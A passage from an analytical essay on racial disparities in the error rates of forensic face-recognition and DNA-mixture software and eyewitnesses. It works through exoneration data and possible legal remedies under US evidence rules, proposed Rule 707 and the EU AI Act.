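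At that setting, one program in NIST's examples had a false positive rate about 19 times as high for West African women as for East European women, and about 200 times as high for East Asian women. Another program stayed within three times the East European rate for every group. These ratios partly reflect how many women from each group are in the database: 94,115 East Asian, 27,994 East European and 10,675 West African. Adjusting for those numbers reduces the 200 to about 60 and raises the 19 to about 50. So the first program may be almost equally poor at telling East Asian women apart and telling West African women apart, even though its false positive rate is about ten times as high for East Asian women.

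NIST also compares pairs of photographs directly, which is closer to checking whether a suspect is the person on a recording. Using good photographs, one program wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of different Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 pairs of different Nigerian women over 65. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that such differences can arise when developers train a program on too few faces from a group, and that they appear even in pristine images.

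A court can't infer much about one program from the average results of many programs, and even less from results published several years ago. It needs test results for the version and threshold that the police used.

### DNA mixtures and genetic diversity

The best evidence on DNA software comes from simulations by Rori Rohlfs's research group. Flores, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Decreased accuracy of forensic DNA mixture analysis*, compared 83 human groups with different levels of genetic diversity. Forensic laboratories look at places in the genome where people carry different variants. Diversity at one place is

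1 − Σp²

where p is the frequency of each variant and the sum covers all the variants. This is the probability that two randomly chosen copies differ. The average ranged from 0.67 in the least diverse group to 0.80 in the most diverse.

The researchers used published variant frequencies to create artificial DNA profiles, combined them into mixtures, and calculated a likelihood ratio for someone who had not contributed. They counted any ratio above 1 as a false inclusion because it favors the claim that this person contributed. They did this 100,000 times for each group and each number of contributors from two to six.

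False inclusions were more common in less diverse groups. With six contributors, the rate reached 0.93% in a group with a diversity of 0.68. With three contributors, the highest rate was 0.015%, and 36 of the 83 groups had at least one false inclusion in 100,000 mixtures. Rates based on one or two simulated mistakes are very imprecise, but the overall trend was strong with three or more contributors.

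Small differences in genetic diversity can produce large differences in risk because they compound across the places tested in the genome. Suppose that, at any one place, a six-person mixture contains all of an innocent person's variants by chance 70% of the time for group A and 60% of the time for group B. Flores and colleagues used 13 such places. If the places are independent, the chance of a coincidence at all 13 is 0.7¹³, or about 0.97%, for A and 0.6¹³, or about 0.13%, for B, which makes A's risk more than seven times B's.

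To calculate a likelihood ratio, the software needs data on how common each variant is in the population the contributors come from. In a criminal case, nobody knows for certain which reference population is right. In a second set of simulations with 26 groups, Flores and colleagues found that false inclusions increased as the reference population became genetically more distant from the contributors' actual population.

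These results don't show how often courts convict people because of false inclusions. A likelihood ratio barely above 1 would hardly persuade a prosecutor, although the researchers report the same trend with stricter cutoffs. They tested one free program, not the commercial ones that most laboratories use. They also assumed that the DNA profiles of all other contributors were already known, which makes the task easier than usual. They did not label the groups by race, because the published samples may not represent the social groups they were named after. Anyone applying causal equal protection would still have to show that membership in a socially salient group leads to the higher error rate.

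The estimates also depend on the frequency data. *Allele frequencies and minor contributor match statistic convergence using simulated population replicates* (2022) examined the claim about low diversity, using 200 simulated US populations and 2,400 mixtures. The likelihood ratios from the simulated populations differed starkly from those based on published data. There seems to be no direct reply to the 2024 results.

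Commercial programs need the same kind of tests. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) cites a claim by the creator of STRmix, a leading program, that laboratories had used it in more than 220,000 cases. The paper also describes a 2016 case in which two leading programs produced different conclusions about the same sample. At least one of them must have been misleading, and an average accuracy figure would not have shown which.

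### Human witnesses

Eyewitnesses also make racially unequal errors, so a tool with a racial disparity may replace a witness who has one too. The 56% figure that Di Bello and O'Neil use comes from a 2001 meta-analysis by the psychologists Christian Meissner and John Brigham. It combined 39 papers in which nearly 5,000 participants looked at faces and later tried to recognize them. Participants were 1.56 times as likely to falsely recognize a new face of another race as a new face of their own race. A larger 2022 meta-analysis by Jungwon Lee and Steven Penrod also found that people recognize faces of other races less well.

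The factor of 1.56 for witnesses is much smaller than NIST's 19, but it could add more mistakes because people make many more of them than good software does. In NIST's example, the false positive rate rises from 0.2% to about 3.8%, an increase of 3.6 percentage points. If witnesses wrongly picked out 10% of innocent suspects of their own race, a 56% increase would raise that to 15.6% for suspects of another race, an increase of 5.6 points.

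Black witnesses are also worse at recognizing white faces than Black faces. Suppose 80% of witnesses are white, whatever the suspect's race. With the same made-up 10% error rate for same-race witnesses, they would misidentify about 14.5% of innocent Black suspects and 11.1% of innocent white suspects. The risk for Black suspects would be about 30% higher, rather than 56%. If witnesses were always the same race as the suspect, this bias would produce no difference in risk.

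### From a false match to a conviction

In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a face search returned an old photograph of her and the victim picked her photograph out of a line-up. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that she was eight months pregnant and was detained for 11 hours, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Prosecutors dropped the case about a month later.

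The line-up was not independent support for the match. The program had searched a large collection of photographs for someone who resembled the offender, so the victim was likely to see the resemblance too. Suppose witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time. An identification then has a likelihood ratio of 6. If software chose the innocent suspect for a close resemblance, and witnesses pick out such a person 40% of the time, the ratio is only 1.5. An investigator who multiplied the match's likelihood ratio by 6 would overstate the combined evidence by a factor of four.

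A disparity in false matches can grow or shrink before a verdict. Suppose a program returns innocent members of group A as candidates three times as often as innocent members of group B. If human reviewers reject 90% of the false candidates from each group, most of these people avoid arrest, but A's risk is still three times B's. If the reviewers belong to B, they might be 56% more likely to accept a false candidate from A than one from B, which would raise the ratio to about 4.7. The risks would be equal only if reviewers accepted false candidates from A a third as often as those from B.

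According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), a trained operator in the UK police examines the candidates and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer, who considers the other evidence. The National Physical Laboratory did not test this human review, so its results can't show whether reviewers reduce or increase the disparity.

An alibi can end the case at the next stage, but some people are better able to prove where they were. A worker with a time-stamped entry card may be able to clear their name more easily than someone who was at home alone. Bail matters too, because most convictions in the United States follow guilty pleas, and an innocent person who can't afford bail may accept a deal as the quickest way home. No jury then weighs the match, so its correct weight and the defense's right to challenge it make no difference.

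Woodruff's case shows that human review and a line-up can fail to catch a false match, but it doesn't count as a false conviction because it ended before a plea or a verdict. By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists knew of at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition. Nobody knows how many other innocent people police have arrested this way, or how many searches led to no arrest, so the nine cases can't be used to calculate a rate of wrongful arrest for any group.

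Quinn reports in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* that British police commissioners said nobody had so far shown harm in an individual case. This is only mildly reassuring, because a person arrested by mistake may never learn that a face search started the investigation, and a person convicted by mistake must prove the mistake before they can show harm.

### Why nobody can count the innocent

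To estimate P(convicted | innocent), a researcher needs to know how many innocent people went on trial and how many of them the court convicted. Neither number is available, because a verdict doesn't prove whether a defendant was innocent. Courts acquit some guilty defendants, and most false convictions probably never come to light.

The number of false convictions in each group is not enough to compare their risks, because one group may have more innocent defendants. If every innocent defendant faces a 5% risk, and there are 100 of them in one group and 200 in the other, the courts will on average falsely convict 5 people from the first group and 10 from the second. Someone who saw only these counts might conclude that the second group faced twice the risk.

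In practice, researchers see even less, because they know only about the people whom someone later exonerated. For each group,

exonerations = innocent defendants × risk of false conviction × chance of exoneration

If five people in the first group and ten in the second are falsely convicted, and their chances of exoneration are 40% and 20%, the records will show two exonerations in each group. A reader could not tell from these records that the number of false convictions differed, or why.

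### What the exoneration records show

A 2022 report on race by the National Registry of Exonerations, which lists known exonerations in the United States since 1989, found that Black people accounted for 13.6% of the population but 53% of the 3,200 exonerations on the list. The registry estimated that innocent Black people were about seven times as likely as innocent white people to be falsely convicted of a serious crime. The ratio was about 7.5 for murder, nearly 8 for sexual assault and 19 for drug crimes.

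These ratios compare all innocent people in the country, most of whom never go on trial, so they include the risk that police will suspect an innocent person and that prosecutors will charge them. Suppose a town has 10,000 innocent residents of each race, and prosecutors wrongly charge 70 of the Black residents and 10 of the white ones. If the court convicts a tenth of each group, 7 innocent Black people and 1 innocent white person go to prison. Black residents are seven times as likely to suffer a false conviction, even though innocent defendants of both races face the same 10% risk. This is a serious injustice, but it may start before the trial.

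The registry also estimated that Black people convicted of murder were about 80% more likely to be innocent than others convicted of murder. The estimate compares P(innocent | convicted), which rises when police bring more innocent people to court, as in the earlier example of the careless police. It is evidence that something goes wrong more often in cases against Black defendants, but it doesn't show whether the court or the investigation is to blame.

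The drug figure depends heavily on who looks for mistakes. Many of those exonerations come from Harris County, Texas, where people pleaded guilty to possessing drugs and the county laboratory later tested the substances and found no drugs. If a county stops testing once a defendant pleads guilty, the same mistake there will never appear in exoneration records. A high number of exonerations may therefore mean that a county makes many mistakes or that it checks for them.

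The economists David Bjerk and Eric Helland tried to separate false convictions from the chance of discovering them. Their 2020 study used exonerations through DNA testing, which can sometimes prove innocence many years later. The idea is easiest to see as an equation for each race:

DNA exonerations per conviction = share of convicted people who are innocent × chance that DNA testing clears an innocent one

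If Black convicts have twice as many DNA exonerations per conviction as white convicts, then the share of convicts who are innocent is also twice as high among Black convicts, provided that testing is equally likely to exonerate innocent people of both races. The true ratio is more than two if innocent Black convicts are less likely than innocent white convicts to be exonerated, and less than two only if they are more likely.

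Bjerk and Helland concluded that the share of innocent people was significantly higher among Black people convicted of rape than among white people convicted of rape. They thought DNA exonerations were much less informative about murder. That seems reasonable, because a rapist often leaves DNA that can show who did it, while many murders leave no such sample, and whether one exists may depend on the kind of murder.

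Even the result for rape concerns the share of convicted people who are innocent, P(innocent | convicted). If white victims misidentified Black strangers more often, more innocent Black men would go on trial, and that share could rise among Black convicts even if juries treated every innocent defendant alike. Most of the DNA exonerations also come from trials held before testing was routine, so they provide little evidence about cases today in which the DNA software itself may cause the mistake.

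### What a tool audit can establish

The testers in an audit know which matches are false, information that the exoneration records lack. An audit can also come closer to a causal comparison than police statistics do. If the testers photograph everyone with the same cameras and in the same places, a gap in error rates is less likely to result from worse photographs of one group. They can reduce the remaining doubt by matching the volunteers for age.

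But an audit measures only how often the tool makes false matches. It doesn't include the suspects, reviewers, plea offers and juries that affect how often courts convict innocent defendants who were falsely matched. An experiment with mock jurors could help estimate that rate, but their verdicts don't send anyone to prison, and the experiment wouldn't show how police chose whom to search for.

If an audit finds that the error rate is close to zero for every group at the setting the police use, the tool can add very little to anyone's risk of false conviction through false matches, however juries respond to them. If the error rate is three times as high for one group, the tool may put that group at greater risk, but the difference in the risk of false conviction could be smaller or larger than threefold. Neither conclusion is reliable if the audit used a smaller database, better photographs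 or a different threshold than the police do.

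## What courts and lawmakers can do about an unequal risk

The matching tool in the earlier example has a false match rate of 1 in 100 for group A and 1 in 1,000 for group B, and it detects 90% of true matches in both. Suppose police use it on 10,000 innocent and 1,000 guilty suspects from each group, so the odds of guilt before any match are 1 to 10. For simplicity, suppose also that every suspect goes to trial and that jurors convict when they are at least 85% sure. They will then convict every suspect who has a match and no one else.

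The table lists the remedies roughly in the order a decision-maker might consider them, with the results of each. The figures for corroboration and leads depend on further made-up assumptions, explained below.

| Remedy | Innocent A convicted | Innocent B convicted | Guilty A acquitted | Guilty B acquitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Improve the tool for A | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
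| Raise A's threshold | 10 | 10 | 250 | 100 |
| Tell jurors each group's error rate | 100 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Require corroboration | 5 | 0.5 | 280 | 280 |
| Use matches only as leads | 1 | 0.1 | 460 | 460 |
| Exclude the tool | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

How much the last two columns matter depends partly on why a false acquittal is bad. People usually worry about further crime. Di Bello and O'Neil note that on a retributive theory of punishment, the harm is instead that a guilty person escapes deserved censure.

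### Improving the tool

If developers can bring A's false match rate down to B's without missing more culprits, they should. This would make innocent members of A safer without raising anyone else's risk, though it would take time and money.

Improving a program later doesn't help someone on trial now, unless the laboratory can rerun the comparison. *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* describes a dispute over the Alcotest 7110, a breath-alcohol machine. An expert found 19,500 errors in its code and thought nine of them could affect a reading. The court still allowed the reading as evidence, partly because the expert couldn't say with reasonable certainty that the errors had made it false. It did order changes to the program for future use.

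That reasoning would be a poor answer to a defendant from A, whose complaint is about facing a higher risk and doesn't depend on showing that the tool was wrong in this case. Lawmakers can avoid the problem by requiring independent tests before police adopt a tool, and by deciding in advance which measure of fairness it must meet. If the standard is equal risk, the false match rate within each group is a better starting point than average accuracy.

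A large enough new test would reveal a failed improvement. When a tool makes no mistakes in 300 independent comparisons between different members of A, testers can be about 95% confident that its false match rate is below 1 in 100. To be equally confident that it is below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 comparisons without a mistake.

### A higher threshold for one group

Until a better tool exists, the laboratory could require a higher similarity score before declaring a match for a member of A. Suppose this lowers A's false match rate to 1 in 1,000, matching B's, but cuts its hit rate from 90% to 75%. Innocent people in both groups then face the same risk of a false match. The likelihood ratio of a match is 750 for A (0.75 ÷ 0.001) and 900 for B. The probability of guilt after a match is 98.7% for A and 98.9% for B, so jurors have little reason to treat the two differently. Requiring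 a higher score is more dependable than asking jurors to discount A's matches, which equalizes the risks only by coincidence.

The higher threshold prevents 90 false convictions and causes 150 more false acquittals. If a false conviction is nine times as bad as a false acquittal, the change is worthwhile even without any concern for equality, and A's innocent members could demand it as due protection. The same isn't true for B, where a higher threshold that also cut false matches tenfold and the hit rate to 75% would prevent 9 false convictions and cause 150 more false acquittals. So weighing the harms of the two errors can also favor different thresholds.

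Some of the 150 acquittals are also less of a loss than they seem. The new threshold discards 240 of A's matches, 150 to guilty people and 90 to innocent ones, so someone with one of these borderline matches is only 62.5% likely to be guilty, well short of 85%. Jurors convicted these people because the word "match" covered both borderline and strong scores.

Under a stricter standard of proof, raising the threshold would instead equalize the risks by increasing A's. If jurors needed to be 95% sure of guilt, they would acquit everyone in A under the old threshold, because a match would make guilt only 90% likely. Under the higher threshold, they would convict 750 guilty members of A, but also 10 innocent ones.

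Guilty members of A now escape detection 25% of the time, compared with 10% for B. This violates the half of causal equal protection that concerns false acquittals, though not the right that Di Bello and O'Neil defend. A burglar from B seems to have only a weak complaint that burglars from A are more likely to get away with it, since neither is entitled to. Victims have a stronger complaint, because if A's offenders mostly harm other members of A, the group is better protected from false conviction but less protected from crime.

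Lawmakers should count the unequal risk as a harm, but not one they must eliminate whatever the consequences. They could make both error rates equal by making the tool less accurate for B, ignoring about a sixth of its matches and inventing a few at random, but that would free 150 more guilty people and protect nobody.

In practice, someone has to decide who belongs to A. If operators mistakenly apply B's threshold to a tenth of A's innocent members, A's average false match rate will be 0.19%, nearly double the target. Testers could detect such mistakes by giving operators photographs of people whose group is hard to judge. Police could avoid classifying anyone by raising the threshold for everybody, but they would then miss more culprits from B while making B's innocent members only slightly safer from false matches.

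### Telling jurors the error rates

Di Bello and O'Neil point out that accuracy is already a reason to tell jurors how often a kind of evidence misleads, regardless of one's views on equality. They cite *State v. Henderson*, a 2011 decision in which New Jersey's Supreme Court required judges to instruct jurors about sources of error in eyewitness identification, including that people are worse at identifying someone of another race. Under that instruction, judges tell jurors the direction of the effect but not its size. With a matching tool, a judge could also give them a number.

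In the running example, telling jurors the error rate for A changes no verdicts, because a match still makes a member of A 90% likely to be guilty and jurors need only 85% to convict. If they needed 95% and had believed the error rate for A was 1 in 1,000, learning the actual rate would lead them to acquit 100 innocent members of A they would otherwise have convicted, but also 900 guilty ones.

Researchers can check whether jurors use a disclosed error rate by giving mock jurors the same case file with different rates. If those who read "1 in 100" convict as often as those who read "1 in 1,000", disclosure isn't working as a remedy, perhaps because jurors assume that a computer must be right.

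### Corroboration, leads and exclusion

A court could refuse to convict on a match unless prosecutors also have independent evidence. Suppose they can find such evidence against 80% of guilty suspects and 5% of innocent ones. False convictions fall from 100 to 5 in A and from 10 to 0.5 in B. The risk to innocent people falls by 95% in both groups, but an innocent member of A still runs ten times the risk of an innocent member of B. The rule also frees another 180 guilty people in each group, but in B it spares fewer than ten innocent people.

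The corroboration has to be independent of the software's match, which can be hard to achieve. A witness's identification adds little if the software chose the suspect for resembling the culprit. Some scholars have proposed requiring a second program to confirm the first. If the second program also wrongly matches 1 in 100 innocent members of A, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first program's, both will be wrong about only 1 in 10,000. But if it repeats half of the first program's mistakes, perhaps because both developers used similar photographs for training, both will be wrong about 1 in 200. Testing both programs on the same pairs of photographs of different people would show how many mistakes they share.

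Courts or lawmakers could also let police use a match as a lead but keep it from the jury. The other evidence must then be strong enough to convict by itself. Suppose police find such evidence against 60% of the guilty suspects with a match and 1% of the innocent ones. Very few innocent people go to prison, but A's risk is again ten times B's, because a match leads police to investigate ten times as many of A's innocent members as B's.

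Di Bello and O'Neil divide the chance that a prosecutor will present a piece of evidence into three parts: the chance that it exists, the chance that someone finds it if it exists, and the chance that the prosecutor uses it once it is found. Keeping a false match from the jury affects only its use in court, and the match can still lead police to other misleading evidence. A defense lawyer who never hears about the match can't ask whether it influenced a witness, so it may be harder to notice that the remedy has failed. For the defense to find out, police would have to record every search, including those that led nowhere, and disclose the relevant ones.

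Excluding the tool stops it from adding to anyone's risk of false conviction. In the example, exclusion would spare 100 innocent people in A and 10 in B, but it would also free another 900 guilty people in each group. For someone who thinks a false conviction is nine times as bad as a false acquittal, exclusion does as much harm as good in A and far more harm than good in B. Raising the threshold for A is much better than excluding the tool or doing nothing.

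The actual loss would probably be smaller, because prosecutors would look for other evidence. But if they relied more on eyewitnesses, they could replace one racially unequal source of error with another. *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* advises comparing algorithms with the human processes they replace, which seems right here. If eyewitness errors in the same kinds of cases are more unequal than the tool's, excluding the tool makes the inequality worse.

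Exclusion is much easier to defend for risk scores. If nobody knows how well a score indicates whether the defendant committed the crime on trial, there is no basis for claiming that excluding it will free many guilty people.

### Letting the defense test the software

To choose among these remedies, a court needs to know the error rate for people like the defendant. Developers' studies may not show this rate. Abebe and colleagues report that the chief executive of the company that makes TrueAllele, a leading DNA program, co-authored seven of eight validation studies of the program. Independent studies may not show this rate either, because the test cases researchers choose may not resemble the case in court.

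The average false match rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. If only 5% of the people in a validation study belong to A, the tool in the running example will appear to make about 1 false match in 690 comparisons. A defendant from A would want to know that the rate for A is 1 in 100.

Abebe and colleagues propose that the defense should choose both the conditions of the test and the measure of success. Their definition is simple. Let F be a family of test distributions, each representing one kind of input relevant to the case, such as DNA mixtures with the same number of contributors. Let "check" be a test of performance, such as an error rate below some limit. A tool T passes if

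check(T, Q) = Pass for every Q in F

The tool has to do well on the relevant set of cases where it performs worst, not just on average. The defense could include sets such as photographs of people of the defendant's ethnicity, photographs taken at night, or night photographs of people of that ethnicity. The tool also fails the check if there is too little data on a group to estimate the error rate with confidence, which gives developers a reason to test it on minorities.

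A defense lawyer could keep testing a tool on different subgroups until it fails on one. If a good tool has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent tests by bad luck, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. To guard against this, Abebe and colleagues rely partly on the rule that evidence must be relevant, which would let prosecutors object to unreasonable tests. Judges should probably also ask how many tests the defense ran.

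Even if it worked perfectly, this proposal would not guarantee equal risk. A tool with false match rates of 1 in 2,000 for group A and 1 in a million for group B would meet a limit of 1 in 1,000 for both groups, although false matches would be 500 times as common for group A. The test ensures that a tool is good enough for each group, which is closer to due protection than to equal risk.

All of this requires access to the software. Reading the source code can reveal programming mistakes, but usually not how often the program is wrong, so the defense needs to run the program. *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* reports that TrueAllele's developer lets defendants use the program for a limited time without seeing the code, while some academics have in effect been unable to get research licenses for other forensic software. The chapter recommends giving defense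 experts and researchers licenses by default, along with the training data, earlier results from the same sample, and the source code where they need it to understand the program's assumptions. Under its proposal, developers could not withhold material code as a trade secret. Access also has to come early, because testing only at trial can't help defendants who plead guilty.

### What American law requires

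Under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, judges may exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its value as proof. They don't have to compare the defendant's risk with anyone else's. A judge would probably admit a match against a member of A under this rule, because evidence with a likelihood ratio of 90 is strong. The rule would be more useful against a prosecutor who quoted the average error rate without mentioning the higher one for A.

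Rule 404 comes closer to the equal-risk standard in practice. Prosecutors may not use a person's character or past crimes to argue that the person acted the same way this time, but they may use past acts for other purposes, such as showing a motive. Defendants may offer evidence of their own good character, though prosecutors can then rebut it. This largely matches how Di Bello and O'Neil treat past crimes, motives and exculpatory profiles. A risk score based mainly on the defendant's record would be hard to admit under this rule, but it isn't clear that growing up in a violent home counts as "character".

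There are also large exceptions. Rules 413 and 414 allow evidence of earlier sexual offenses in cases of sexual assault and child molestation. Di Bello and colleagues open their 2024 paper with such a case, in which prosecutors want to use the defendant's similar past acts to support a victim's testimony. Rule 609 allows prosecutors to use some past convictions to attack the honesty of a defendant who testifies. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, found that many courts had misapplied Rule 609 by admitting convictions that were similar to the crime charged or otherwise inflammatory. It voted 7 to 2 for a stricter test for convictions that didn't involve dishonesty. If that test takes effect, testifying may add less to the risk of false conviction for innocent defendants with a record.

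The US Constitution adds little protection against an unequal risk of false conviction. Stein distinguishes risks of error that come from the burden and standard of proof, from the parties' power to present and challenge evidence, and from the quality of the evidence. Constitutional law closely regulates the burden of proof and the parties' powers, but it generally doesn't regulate the quality of the evidence unless using it would be "fundamentally unfair", as when the government knowingly relies on false testimony. A jury may even convict on a DNA statistic without corroboration.

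The Equal Protection Clause may obstruct the most effective remedy, a higher threshold for Black suspects. The clause forbids the state to deliberately treat people differently because of race. A tool that merely works less well for one race probably doesn't violate it, but setting a different threshold by race would be deliberate, so courts would apply strict scrutiny. The state would have to show that it has a compelling purpose and has tailored the racial rule narrowly to it. Preventing false convictions is a plausible compelling purpose, but the state would also have to explain why it couldn't improve the tool or raise the threshold for everyone.

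So a state may be legally safer leaving a tenfold racial disparity in place than using race to correct it. Causal equal protection may instead require the state to use race to equalize the risk. If the laboratory can measure what causes the errors, such as poor lighting in photographs, the state could satisfy both the law and causal equal protection by setting stricter thresholds where that cause is present, as with addresses in the eyewitness example.

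### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 already requires expert testimony in US courts to rest on reliable methods. But a prosecutor may be able to avoid that rule by presenting software output through someone who merely "pressed the button". Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards to the output when no expert testifies.

The first draft covered "machine-generated" evidence and was open for public comment from August 2025 to February 2026. After critics said this term was too broad, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules redrafted the rule in May 2026 to cover artificial intelligence. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced its output reliably, and would require notice to the other side. Its explanatory note suggests that judges consider whether independent evaluators have tested the system, whether the other side has access to it, and whether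 the training data are representative enough for "the population involved in the case at hand".

That last question could matter a great deal to a defendant from A, but it concerns whether the tool is reliable for A, not whether it is equally reliable for A and B. If judges thought an error rate of 1 in 100 was acceptable, they would admit the match and leave the tenfold difference in place. If they thought it was too high, they might exclude matches against A while admitting them against B. In the running example, innocent members of B would then bear all the tool's risk, and all the guilty members of A would go free.

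The rule is a long way from taking effect. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* estimated that any version was more than three years away. In June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee that supervises the federal rules decided not to recommend action and sent the proposal back for further study. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary. By November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, the rule would bind only federal courts, and states conduct most American criminal trials.

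### The EU AI Act

The European Union regulates the tools and leaves most questions of admissibility to its member states. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI as high-risk if police or prosecutors use it to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal cases. Systems that identify people remotely by their faces are also high-risk. A DNA program may fall outside the Act if it does not count as AI.

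Providers of high-risk systems must use sufficiently representative data, look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. Where appropriate, their instructions must describe how well the system performs for particular groups. Those instructions go to the police force or other body that uses the system, so defendants may still need a court order to see them.

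The Act originally required these duties to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest. The original text also gave public authorities until August 2, 2030 to make the systems they already used comply. A judge in late 2026 therefore can't assume that a tool was built to meet these requirements.

Since February 2025, it has been illegal to use AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The prohibition exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. This resembles the philosophers' distinction between profiles and evidence from the crime, but the prohibition concerns prediction rather than proof of guilt, and it may not cover a system that combines a profile with other information.

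The Act also bars police from relying solely on a face search of recorded footage to make a decision that harms someone legally. This is a kind of corroboration rule and, like the one in the running example, can lower everyone's risk without making the risks equal. The duties on bias come closest to the equal-risk standard because they require providers to look for differences between groups and respond to them. But the Act sets no maximum difference in false match rates, so a provider that reported rates of 1 in 100 for group A and 1 in 1,000 for group B might still comply if it had taken measures that regulators considered appropriate.
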